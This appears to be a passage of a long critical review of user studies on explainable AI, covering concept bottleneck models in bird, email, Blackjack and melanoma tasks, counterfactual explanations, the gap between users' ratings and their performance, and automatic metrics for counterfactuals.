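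Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people are willing to interact. This is plausible, but it rests on two tasks that differ in several ways, including how well the models detected their concepts. In a test on 1,000 emails, the email model detected only 7% of the prompts to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply. Two of the researchers also labelled the concepts in the study's items by hand, and agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74% for emails. The weaker email results could come from vague concepts, poor detection or people's familiarity with email.

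Changeable concepts also had little effect on attitudes. People who could change concepts were more confident in their answers than people without support for sparrows, but not for emails. Overall trust in the model didn't differ between the groups. People who had actually changed concepts were slightly less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the model could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes more closely.

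An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, limited to photographs that the model had classified correctly, suggests that wrongly detected concepts can also lead people to reject correct advice. As the number of wrong concepts rose, people who could not change the concepts seemed to reject the correct label more often, while people who could change them did not. The difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant by itself. If the effect is real, letting people correct concepts may keep them willing to follow a model that is right for partly wrong reasons.

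### Blackjack

In Furby and colleagues' study with lay people, a concept bottleneck model recommended whether Blackjack players should take another card, stand or surrender. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. A published strategy guide determined the correct move. Half of the 104 players had a model that was right 98.9% of the time. The other half had one that was right 81.3% of the time, because the aces and sevens in its training pictures had a different design. In each half, one group saw only the recommended move, a second also saw the concepts, a third could also change the concepts, and a fourth could change them and saw saliency maps too.

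Players chose the correct move 74% of the time in their first game, before the model was switched on. With the stronger model, they were right 85% of the time when they saw only its recommendation and 91% when they also saw fixed concepts. With the weaker model, the figures were 78% and 81%. Furby and colleagues report that concepts significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.042), but they used a one-sided test, which can only detect an improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, and this was one of several comparisons, so the result is encouraging but weak.

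Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 did, and their accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the others (p = 0.20, again one-sided). The summary table lists 83.3% for players who changed concepts and 84.7% for players who didn't, but the labels are probably swapped, since only the reverse gives the reported overall average of 83.6%. With the weaker model and no saliency maps, players who changed concepts scored 84% and those who didn't scored 76%. With the stronger model, the scores were 84% and 87%. Changing concepts may well help more when the model makes more mistakes, but each of these subgroups is part of a group of only 13 people.

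The study is more informative about how people use the option to change concepts. Furby and colleagues separated corrections, in which a player moved a concept's slider once to near one end of the scale, from other adjustments, which suggest that the player was exploring. Of the 243 changes, 160 were adjustments, and players later undid 60 changes, so people seem to ask what-if questions when they can. But only 29 changes (12%) altered the recommended move, so most did not produce a counterfactual.

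Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups, the lack of an unaided group, and the sliders. Many of the concepts were yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's card was worth ten, and it isn't clear what setting such a fact to 0.6 means. Some of the exploration may therefore have been confusion about the controls.

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often players agreed with the model, and warn that interventions can lead to over-trust because they raised agreement without always raising accuracy. The warning doesn't fit the stronger model. Players agreed with it about 80% of the time and would have made far better moves by agreeing every time. One passage of the paper compares agreement with accuracies of 99.8% and 96.4%, but these are the models' accuracies on *concepts*. Compared with the correct figure of 81.3%, the 75% agreement with the weaker model looks fairly sensible.

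### Simulated corrections and real ones

Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections had created the expectation that interventions would help. Furby and colleagues repeated this test with changes that people had actually made. The concept values mostly became more accurate, but the labels mostly did not. The stronger Blackjack model became less accurate as players made more changes, and only the weaker one benefited.

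One reason is that a simulation never replaces a right value with a wrong one. Bogani and colleagues' participants changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. If one of the six concepts is wrong, these rates give an average of 0.33 corrections and $5 \times 0.05 = 0.25$ new errors per photograph. For emails, the rates were 22% and 9%, which would give 0.22 corrections and 0.45 new errors. Participants probably made some of these "errors" to see how the label would change, but a model that updates its label after every click processes them the same way as corrections.

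The simulated values can also be unrealistically good. For birds, Koh and colleagues inserted the species' usual attributes rather than what a person had seen in each photograph, so every inserted value gave the model information about the correct species. They call these results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species look alike. The X-ray simulation is more realistic because most of the inserted values came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues took its results as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but wrote that showing this would require careful human studies.

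Even accurate corrections don't always improve a model's output. One of Koh and colleagues' models, trained with little weight on concept accuracy, made slightly larger errors when given the true concept values. Furby and colleagues suspect a similar problem, that their models relied on different concepts from the ones people consider important.

Finally, the simulation scores the model's new label, but in practice a person makes the decision. A radiologist who notices that an apparent bone spur is an imaging artefact may already know the right grade. Correcting the model then improves its output but not the diagnosis.

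### Playing without the explanations

Concept explanations might also help by teaching people the task, which could benefit them even after the model is gone. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested this with two computer games. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert AI player with or without explanations, and then played three more scored games on their own. They could not change any concepts.

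In Connect 4, where players try to get four tokens in a row, a typical explanation for choosing a column was that it gave control of the centre and made three in a row. The 75 participants were in five groups of 15. People who saw these explanations improved significantly more than those who saw no information about the expert's moves, those who saw only the moves, and those who saw the moves with numerical values.

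The same kind of explanation didn't help in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The game moves quickly and several concepts apply at nearly every step, so the explanations were long and repetitive. Only a version that left out less urgent concepts and combined repeated actions into one instruction led to significantly more improvement than no explanation. This suggests that explanations with named concepts can fail to help if they present too many concepts at once or present them too quickly.

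However, the scoring may have favoured concept explanations. Das and colleagues scored players with the reward function they had used to train the AI. In Connect 4, this function gave points for the concepts the explanations mentioned, such as making three in a row. A player who copied these patterns would score higher even without winning more games, so win rates would have been a better measure of learning. The groups were also small, as Bogani and colleagues point out.

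### Doctors diagnosing skin lesions

Specialists already know the concepts in their field, so they might benefit more from concept explanations than lay people do. Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors to tell melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in ten photographs. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about seven of the photographs. Seven of the doctors changed concepts.

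The doctors made the correct diagnosis 78% of the time. When they changed no concepts, they agreed with the model about 82% of the time, well above its accuracy of 70%. When they changed at least one concept, they agreed with its original label 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions help people match their trust to the model's accuracy. But the doctors' doubts may have caused the interventions, because they may have examined the concepts more closely when they already doubted the label. The study also didn't have doctors make diagnoses without the model or with its label alone.

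*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) included those comparisons and had 116 participants. The system looks for characteristics that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two, so it is a concept bottleneck followed by a simple counting rule. Clinicians diagnosed images first without the system, then with its diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis plus a list of the detected characteristics and an outline of where each one was. They could not change the characteristics.

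The clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 66.2% when they worked alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation. The increase from 72.3% to 73.2% was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Clinicians with more experience using a dermatoscope, a skin microscope, tended to gain slightly more from the explanations.

Chanda and colleagues report that clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, but these figures overstate the change. Average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust, measured on a scale from 1 to 10, from about 6.7 to 7.0, both increases of less than 4%. The larger percentages are probably averages of the percentage change in each individual rating, which exaggerate increases because going from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and going from 4 to 2 as only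 −50%.

The concepts may not have caused these increases, because participants in the last phase also saw how confident the system was in each diagnosis. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions and found that high confidence scores raised trust but led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses.

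A newer study by some of the same researchers did find an improvement in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, first with the system's label alone and then again with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

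Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better result. The classifier was more accurate than the 2024 one, and participants only had to diagnose, without rating their confidence and trust. The system also showed only the characteristic it was most confident about, whereas the earlier one listed every characteristic it detected, including doubtful ones. This last reason fits the Lunar Lander result, in which shorter explanations helped and full ones didn't.

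But everyone saw the explanations second, so the improvement could come from looking at the images twice. Chanda and colleagues reply that, according to radiology research, doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. Even so, the second round gave people more practice with the task, and a little practice could plausibly produce a gain of about half an image out of 16. Adding a group that saw only the label in both rounds would show whether the explanations caused the improvement.

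Eye-tracking gave no sign that explanations save effort. When dermatologists agreed with the system, their eyes stopped at an average of 14 points per image without explanations and 17 with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 20 and 23.

For other kinds of explanation, the newest clinical results look more like those from 2024. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a study in which 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics used a system that shows how much each item of patient data contributed to its prediction. The clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve.

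### People, models and both together

An assisted decision should ideally be better than either the person's or the model's decision alone. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in each experiment, and balanced accuracy for the two melanoma studies. Where it gives only one figure for concepts in Blackjack, people saw fixed concepts.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with label | People with label and concepts |
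|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 80 | 81 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 80 | 79 | 82–83 |
| Blackjack, stronger model | 74 | 99 | 85 | 91 |
| Blackjack, weaker model | 74 | 81 | 78 | 81 |
| Skin photographs, 12 doctors | not measured | 70 | not measured | 78 |
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66 | 81 | 72 | 73 |
| Melanoma, 2025 | not measured | 87 | 80 | 83 |

In both melanoma studies and in Blackjack with the stronger model, people would have done better by accepting every recommendation. The melanoma systems' accuracy was measured on their full test sets, so it may have been somewhat different on the images each clinician saw. The explanations didn't persuade people to rely on a model that was better than they were.

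People shown concepts were more accurate than the model on emails, sparrows and the doctors' ten photographs, but in two of these cases the model was less accurate in the study than on its test set. The doctors' model classified 88% of its test images correctly, but only 70% of the images in the study. The email model classified 92% of its test emails correctly, and Bogani and colleagues lowered this to 80% by selecting more of the emails it got wrong. The accuracy of people and model together therefore depends on which items a study includes.

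People who saw fixed email concepts were right about 87% of the time when the model was right and 68% of the time when it was wrong. If the model were right about 92% of emails, as in the usual mix, these people would be right about 85% of the time, well below the model alone. This estimate is rough because the study deliberately included difficult emails. For sparrows, the model's usual accuracy was 81%, so the comparison is fair, but a lead of two or three points is within the margin of error.

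### When the model is wrong

The email study provides the best evidence that concepts can reduce overreliance. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its label answered correctly 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw fixed concepts. The difference was only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.047).

The sparrow study did not reproduce that finding. The concept groups' advantage over people without support came from photographs that the model had classified correctly, which the concept groups got right about 90% of the time and people without support 74%. On photographs that the model got wrong, people with changeable concepts were right 60% of the time. The published averages imply about 70% for people without support, 55% for the label-only group and 50% for people with fixed concepts, though rounding could shift each figure by up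 to five points. None of the differences was significant, but there is no sign that fixed concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes.

Experts also accepted wrong labels, and the overall figures from Furby and colleagues imply that their doctors accepted about half of the model's. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians agreed with 63% of the system's wrong diagnoses when they saw only the label and 68% when they also saw explanations. The change was not significant, with a confidence interval from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of 11. Chanda and colleagues did find that explanations significantly increased overall agreement, by 2.4 points, so the explanations may have made all diagnoses more convincing, right or wrong.

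These results may vary because a concept bottleneck model can make two kinds of mistake. If it misses a striped chest, the grey box won't match the photograph, and an attentive person can notice. If it detects every concept correctly but combines them badly, all the boxes look right and seem to support the wrong label. To find the second kind of mistake, a person has to know how the model combines its concepts, which a list of detected concepts doesn't show. Changing concepts or seeing a counterfactual supplied by the system could reveal the mistake. An experiment could test this by planting both kinds of mistake and comparing how often people catch each with fixed concepts, changeable concepts and concept counterfactuals.

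## What people say they prefer, and how well they then perform

In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 melanoma study, the explanations were rated favorably but did not significantly improve diagnoses. Many studies of explanations collect only ratings, so it matters whether people perform better with the explanations they rate as more useful. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments with ordinary counterfactuals, which change features such as a person's weight rather than concepts.

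### What the rating scales measure

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) measured satisfaction and trust with two common scales from a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The satisfaction scale includes "From the explanation, I understand how the app works" and a statement that the explanation has enough detail. The trust scale includes statements about whether the app's outputs are predictable and whether the person feels wary of it. Causability scales, which come from medical AI, add statements about whether an explanation helped the person understand causes and effects.

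Agreement with such statements is weak evidence of understanding, because people are poor judges of how much they understand. Psychologists have found, for example, that people overestimate how well they understand the way familiar things work, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. People also lack the information to judge some of the statements. For example, a user can't tell whether the explanation shows how accurate the app is without a record of the app's mistakes.

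A high trust score isn't always desirable. The trust scale includes the statement that the app is always correct, and anyone who understands an imperfect model should disagree with that statement.

### An app for drivers who have been drinking

Warren and colleagues tested 127 people on a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person's stomach is full. In a training phase, participants saw the details of 40 people, guessed the app's decision for each, and then saw the right answer in one sentence of text. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group would read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group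 only that he was over the limit. Everyone then took a forward simulation test, predicting the app's decisions for 40 new people without feedback or explanations, before giving their ratings.

| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

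The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, though the difference was only about four correct answers out of 80. Its lead over the causal group was not significant, so *Designing User-Centric Metrics* overstates this experiment's result when it says that people predicted better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations.

The groups ranked differently on satisfaction and trust than on prediction accuracy. The counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group, and trusted the app more. The causal group gave the lowest ratings, so a designer who relied on ratings would conclude that causal explanations are worse than no explanation, even though this group's predictions were, if anything, better than the control group's.

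The control group received an "explanation" that only stated the outcome, yet still gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.2 out of 5 per statement. A satisfaction score somewhat above the middle of the scale may therefore mean very little.

The small gain in accuracy may come from the extra information in the counterfactual rather than from its form. "John drank 4 units" repeats a number already on the screen, while the counterfactual adds that 3 units would have put him under the limit. The alien-feeding game had the same problem. In the training phase, "don't know" also counted as a wrong answer, so a group could score higher just by guessing more often.

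Warren, Byrne and Keane later published an extended version of this work, *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (2024). Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), includes two further experiments, with 136 and 211 people. Warren concludes from all three experiments that counterfactuals improve understanding, are slightly better than causal explanations, and are the kind users prefer.

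In an earlier experiment reviewed by Warren and colleagues, van der Waa and colleagues used a simulated blood-sugar app and found a larger gap between ratings and performance. People who saw contrastive rules reported better understanding than people without explanations, but were no better at predicting what the app would do.

### Categories and numbers

Warren and colleagues also found that people predicted better on questions about categorical features (gender or a full stomach) than on questions about continuous ones (units, weight or drinking time). Accuracy on categorical features rose from training to testing, while accuracy on continuous ones stayed about the same. This happened in all three groups, so practice seems to have caused the improvement, not the explanations. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of possible values matters more than the type of feature. In the materials,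 gender and stomach fullness each had two values, while weight had 36 and drinking time had 60.

The choice of questions suggests a simpler reason. A person could appear in a gender question only if switching their gender would change the app's decision. The same drinks give a woman a higher blood alcohol level than a man of the same weight, so every woman in these questions must have been over the limit and every man under it. The same logic applies to empty and full stomachs. Participants were told which feature to consider, so they could answer every categorical question correctly with a one-line rule. No single cut-off for weight would work as well, because the right answer also depends on the other features. To find out whether people understand categories better, researchers would need questions that can't be answered with such a rule.

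The finding has already influenced the design of explanation methods. Warren, Smyth and Keane, in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, build counterfactuals from categorical features because they expect people to understand them more easily. If they are right, this favours concept counterfactuals, since most concepts are either present or absent. It would also count against showing concepts as numbers, as Furby and colleagues' sliders did.

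### Explanations with nothing in them

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared useful explanations with deliberately empty ones. Online workers solved up to ten practice chess puzzles with help from an AI agent, then up to five test puzzles alone. Each puzzle used either a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, or a pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. When a worker made a wrong move in practice, the agent recommended the best one. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read an empty explanation, which might say that the move was the most advantageous. The third got the recommendation with an "actionable" explanation, which might say that the move forked the king and rook with a pawn.

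Shymanski and colleagues scored each puzzle on moves and time together:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

On the test puzzles, the average was 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.110 after no explanations and 0.102 after empty ones. For someone who needs two moves, 0.129 corresponds to 30 seconds and 0.102 to 48 seconds. The average after actionable explanations was significantly higher than after empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than after none.

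Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, either for satisfaction with the practice and the agent or for how well the explanations explained things. The actionable explanations seemed to get slightly lower marks for explanatory power than the empty ones. A researcher who relied on the ratings would have had no reason to choose the explanations that people learned more from.

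Both halves of this result are weaker than they look. Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, but these are partly failures at the task itself. They also seem to have treated the remaining 208 attempts as independent, although only 70 people made them, and that would make the p-value too small. The two explanation groups had 32 and 35 respondents for the ratings, enough to reliably detect only a large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. A study of this size can't establish that empty explanations are just as satisfying, though Shymanski and colleagues count the lack of a significant difference as support for that hypothesis.

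Other evidence points the same way, though. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small nutrition-app study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised perceived trust about as much as real ones. It therefore makes sense for studies that use ratings to include a group that gets empty explanations. If people like the real explanations no better than the empty ones, their ratings probably reflect just having something to read.

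### Trust measured by what people do

Researchers can also measure trust without asking about it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, criticise self-report scales as unreliable, open to bias and easy to misread, and recorded instead how often people let an AI decide for them. Their 236 participants estimated house prices. Some had label-only support, and the others also saw one of three explanations:

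- scores for how much each feature contributed to the AI's estimate
- a point counterfactual, which described one altered version of the house that the AI would value €50,000 lower
- an interval counterfactual, which gave a range for each feature instead of a single value (for example, a living area of 90 to 100 square metres instead of exactly 95).

In the first of three blocks, participants saw the AI's estimate and tried to give the true price. Compared with the label-only group, the average error on a standardised scale was 0.16 lower with intervals, 0.12 lower with points and 0.10 lower with feature scores. Only the difference for intervals was significant (p = 0.08 for points). Röber and colleagues write of the "superiority" of interval explanations over the other types, but they found no significant differences between the types. The results suggest that intervals are better than no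 explanation, but it is unclear whether they are better than points.

Röber and colleagues treat the lower error as a sign that participants understood the model better. However, participants could see the AI's estimate in this block, so they could get closer to the true price just by moving their guesses towards that estimate. The second block tested understanding more directly by asking participants to guess both the true price and the AI's estimate before seeing either. No explanation significantly improved either guess.

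In the last block, people chose for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the label-only group, but this difference disappeared when the display hid three of the ten features. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI was usually sensible. Measuring these choices avoids the problems of self-report, but the experiment can't show whether the interval group would have relied on a worse model less, because everyone used the same one. An explanation that makes people rely more on any model, good or bad, would produce the same result here and cause overreliance on a worse model.

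### Studies with ratings alone

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people to rate three types of explanation of a model that classifies credit risk: a list of the features behind the prediction ("because X"), an ordinary counterfactual, and a more complex counterfactual with an added "even if" clause. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three features. About 75% of people found the ordinary counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70% for the other two types. Just over half were satisfied with the level of detail in the complex counterfactuals, compared with about 40% for the others. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" of medium complexity.

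The questions nearly guaranteed some of these results. The share of people who found the detail sufficient rose from 35% with one feature to 60% with three, but an explanation with more features contains more detail. Participants also rated whether the model's prediction was accurate, although they had no way to check, and the model was right only 67% of the time. The study is informative about which sentences people find easy to read, but it can't show which would help them predict or decide anything, because nobody had to do either.

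Ratings can also depend on things that have little to do with the method. Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022), in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that people rated counterfactuals from a newer method, CARE, as more practical than those from Wachter and colleagues' original method. But CARE gave five suggestions per case and the older method gave one, and people always rated CARE's suggestions before the older method's. The ratings also depended on whether the model predicted someone's income or a student's grade.

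*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) found that preferences depended on the situation. Seventeen people, recruited through personal contacts, imagined six confusing moments in an automated home or office and ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. In one scene, a meeting room door was locked. The causal explanation was that it was before 8:30 a.m., and the counterfactual was that the door would be open if it were 8:30 or later.

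Participants did not prefer either causal or counterfactual explanations overall. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something and the explanation gave them a way to do it. They rated the language of causal explanations much higher (4.2 against 2.9 out of 5), but rated the content of the two about equally (3.5 and 3.7). The study had 17 participants, so the differences between situations are only suggestive. The scenes in which people favoured causal explanations also came first, so people may have needed time to get used to counterfactuals. Still, it seems plausible that no single type of explanation suits every situation, in which case averaging ratings across situations hides the information a designer needs.

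### When ratings and performance agree

Perceived and measured usefulness sometimes agree. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) adapted the alien-feeding game so that players could limit the changes a counterfactual suggested. They compared two methods for generating the suggestions with a control group that received none, and analysed data from 70 players. With one of the methods, players performed better and reported more satisfaction and trust.

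A likely reason is that players could see whether the advice worked. If they followed a good suggestion, the alien's health improved, so their ratings could reflect results as well as how convincing the suggestion sounded. The chess players couldn't judge explanations by results in this way, because the agent told every group the best move and only the explanation differed. Ratings may therefore be more trustworthy when people have used an explanation and seen the outcome, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

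### What carries over to concepts

The weaknesses of rating scales should apply to concept explanations too, because they come from people's difficulty in judging their own understanding. Concepts could even make the problem worse. A radiologist knows the term "bone spurs" and may feel that the explanation is clear, even if the model's value for bone spurs also carries other information about the image.

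Familiar terms can also mislead people about the world. In two experiments with 364 people in total, Tešić and Hahn (2022) found that counterfactual explanations of an AI's predictions changed lay people's beliefs about real-world causes. Such changes are usually unjustified, since most AI systems capture only correlations. A patient may wrongly conclude from a counterfactual that reducing a swelling will treat the arthritis, and still be very satisfied with the explanation.

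The effect sizes probably don't carry over. The driving app's users could see all five features in a table and knew they were correct. Someone looking at an X-ray first has to find the concept in the image, and the model may have detected it wrongly. The preference for counterfactuals over causal explanations may not carry over either, because it could depend on the extra fact a counterfactual supplies.

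The chess experiment may be the closest match, although it was not designed to test concept explanations. Its actionable explanations were concept-based in the sense used here, because a fork is a property that people can name and recognise in a position. These explanations seem to have improved performance without improving ratings. But people wrote them, whereas a real system would have to detect the fork and might get it wrong.

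In Müller and Klausing's railway experiment, the ratings of concept explanations did not reveal the AI's reliance on the background, a fault that the concept images were meant to expose. But ratings can also add information that accuracy scores leave out. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, the preference for shorter lists of concepts reflected the extra time that longer lists took.

### What ratings are good for

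People can ignore an explanation they dislike, and then it can't help them. Ratings are easy to collect, and a low one gives early warning of this. In the chess study, the group without explanations seemed, if anything, the most satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. In the smart-home study, participants gave the language of counterfactuals low marks, a problem that better wording could fix. A good rating doesn't guarantee that people will use an explanation, so researchers can also measure use directly, for example by counting how often people open an explanation when they have the choice.

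Satisfaction may also matter in itself to someone affected by a decision. A rejected loan applicant may reasonably want a clear and respectful explanation, but doesn't need to predict the model's output for other applicants, so a forward simulation score is a poor measure of whether the explanation succeeded for them.

This argument is limited because the applicant may also want to contest the decision. A lender that chose explanations by how much they satisfied applicants could end up with the ones that best discourage complaints. An applicant whose file contains a wrong income figure is better off with an explanation that reveals the error, even if the explanation is irritating. Researchers could test this by planting errors in some applicants' files and counting how many people notice them with each type of explanation.

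Relying on ratings alone also favours explanations that confirm what people already believe. Spreitzer and colleagues count consistency with prior beliefs among the properties that make a counterfactual practical, since people tend to ignore information that contradicts their expectations. That is reasonable advice for getting an explanation accepted, but it is nearly the opposite of what people need for finding a model's biases, because the most valuable explanation may be one that seems wrong. The problem extends beyond user studies when researchers use ratings to validate automatic metrics, since a metric that matches people's ratings will favour the same explanations.

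## Automatic metrics compared with human judgement

Developers usually evaluate counterfactual methods with automatic metrics. These metrics could replace user studies if they predicted how people rate explanations or, better, how well people perform with them. A few researchers have tested whether they do, mostly with ordinary counterfactuals and mostly against ratings.

### What the metrics calculate

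Suppose a model $f$ receives an input $x$, and a method proposes the counterfactual $x'$ as a way to get the output $y'$. Evaluations usually cover five properties:

- Validity is the share of counterfactuals that work, meaning that $f(x') = y'$.
- Proximity is the distance from the original, for example $\sum_i |x_i - x'_i| / R_i$, where $R_i$ is the range of feature $i$.
- Sparsity is the number of features that change, $\sum_i \mathbf{1}[x_i \neq x'_i]$. Confusingly, a lower number means a sparser counterfactual.
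- Plausibility is how much the counterfactual resembles real data. One version is the average distance to the $k$ nearest training examples, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} \lVert x' - x_{(j)} \rVert$.
- Diversity usually describes a set of $m$ counterfactuals for the same input. A simple version is the average distance between pairs, $\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x'_i, x'_j)$.

Validity needs no comparison with human judgement, because a counterfactual is false if it doesn't produce the stated output. Dominici and colleagues' bird counterfactuals were valid 99% of the time, compared with 66% to 95% for four existing methods applied to an ordinary concept bottleneck model, which is an advantage whatever users think. The other four properties are guesses about what people want, so they do need that comparison.

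Dominici and colleagues also adapted several of these metrics to concepts. The first measures changes beyond the minimum needed:

$$\Delta\text{-sparsity} = |\,\bar{s}_{\min} - \bar{s}\,|$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average number of concepts the method changes, and $\bar{s}_{\min}$ is the average number needed to reach the nearest real example of the requested class. Since the formula compares two averages, errors can cancel. A method that changes one concept too many for half the images and one too few for the other half gets a perfect score of 0.

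The paper measures plausibility as the overlap with real concept vectors. If $A$ is the set of concepts present in the counterfactual and $B$ the set present in a real example, the overlap is $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. It measures diversity by dividing the number of different counterfactuals by the number of different concept vectors in the training data. It uses "proximity" to mean similarity to the training examples, which other papers count as plausibility, so scores with the same name aren't always comparable.

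The causal concept effect describes the model rather than a single explanation. It is the average change in the probability of class $y$ when concept $i$ goes from absent to present and the other concepts stay the same:

$$\text{effect}_i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f_y(c_{i \to 1}) - f_y(c_{i \to 0})\,]$$

On the bird data, the most influential tenth of the concepts had an average effect of 0.013 in the model trained to generate counterfactuals and 0.009 in the ordinary model. Dominici and colleagues infer that the new model's explanations are simpler. The difference is statistically clear, but it is less than half a percentage point, and the metric doesn't measure whether a reader would notice it.

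### Two counterfactuals for one knee

In the knee X-ray example, the model detected a narrow joint space and bone spurs and output grade 2. Counterfactual A, the one in the paper, makes the joint space normal but leaves the spurs in place, and the model's output becomes grade 1. Counterfactual B removes both findings. The paper doesn't give the model's output for B, but suppose it is also grade 1.

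The plausibility scores also need training data. Suppose radiologists graded the X-rays, every grade 1 knee has neither spurs nor a narrow joint space, and every grade 2 knee has spurs, but only some also have a narrow joint space.

| Metric | Better score | A: spurs only | B: neither finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | yes | yes | yes |
| Sparsity | lower | 1 | 2 |
| Proximity | lower | 1 | 2 |
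| Distance to nearest training examples | lower | 0 | 0 |
| Difference from the minimum number of changes | lower | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap with a real grade 1 knee | higher | 0 | 0/0 |

A scores better than B on sparsity and proximity, which are equal here because each concept is either 0 or 1. Both counterfactuals match real knees exactly, so their distance to the training data is 0. But this metric ignores the grade, and the real knees that match A all have grade 2. The nearest real grade 1 knee is two changes away, so A gets a penalty for changing too few concepts. B matches that knee exactly, but neither has any findings, so their overlap is zero divided by zero and the score depends on how the programmer handles that case.

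Counterfactual A is true of the model but medically wrong, so it suits someone looking for faults but not a student. No single ranking of A and B could suit both. (The causal concept effect would help the person looking for faults. It is 1 for the joint space and 0 for the spurs, so it shows that the model ignores the spurs.)

The scores also leave out whether a change could happen. A joint space narrows as cartilage wears away, which happens much more easily than cartilage growing back, but a change in either direction counts as 1. The scores don't depend on what the reader already knows, either. Counterfactual A is informative to a radiologist who assumed that the model used the spurs, but useless to one who had already noticed that it didn't. The family survey by Sieger and colleagues had shown that people can prefer one of two counterfactuals with the same sparsity.

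### Seven metrics and the ratings of 167 people

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares metrics with ratings most directly. It used three tabular datasets, with models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person had, and whether a patient had heart disease. A single method generated all the counterfactuals by searching for changes that stay near the original and move towards typical members of the requested class. It succeeded for about half of the mushroom and obesity cases and for 25 of the 60 heart patients.

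Liedeker and colleagues chose 85 counterfactuals from the successful results to cover the range of metric scores. Each of the 167 participants saw 12 counterfactuals and answered five questions about each: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The answers to the five questions were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one overall rating.

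Every counterfactual was valid, so validity was not one of the seven metrics. Three were sparsity, proximity and distance to the training data. The other four were:

- diversity *within* one counterfactual, which is higher when the changed features are statistically independent of each other
- an oracle score, which multiplies the model's probability for the requested class by that of a second, separately trained model
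- a trust score, $d_{\text{other}} / d_{\text{pred}}$, which divides the distance to the nearest training examples of any other class by the distance to the nearest examples of the class that the model predicts
- completeness, the share of the five most important features' total importance that belongs to features the counterfactual changes.

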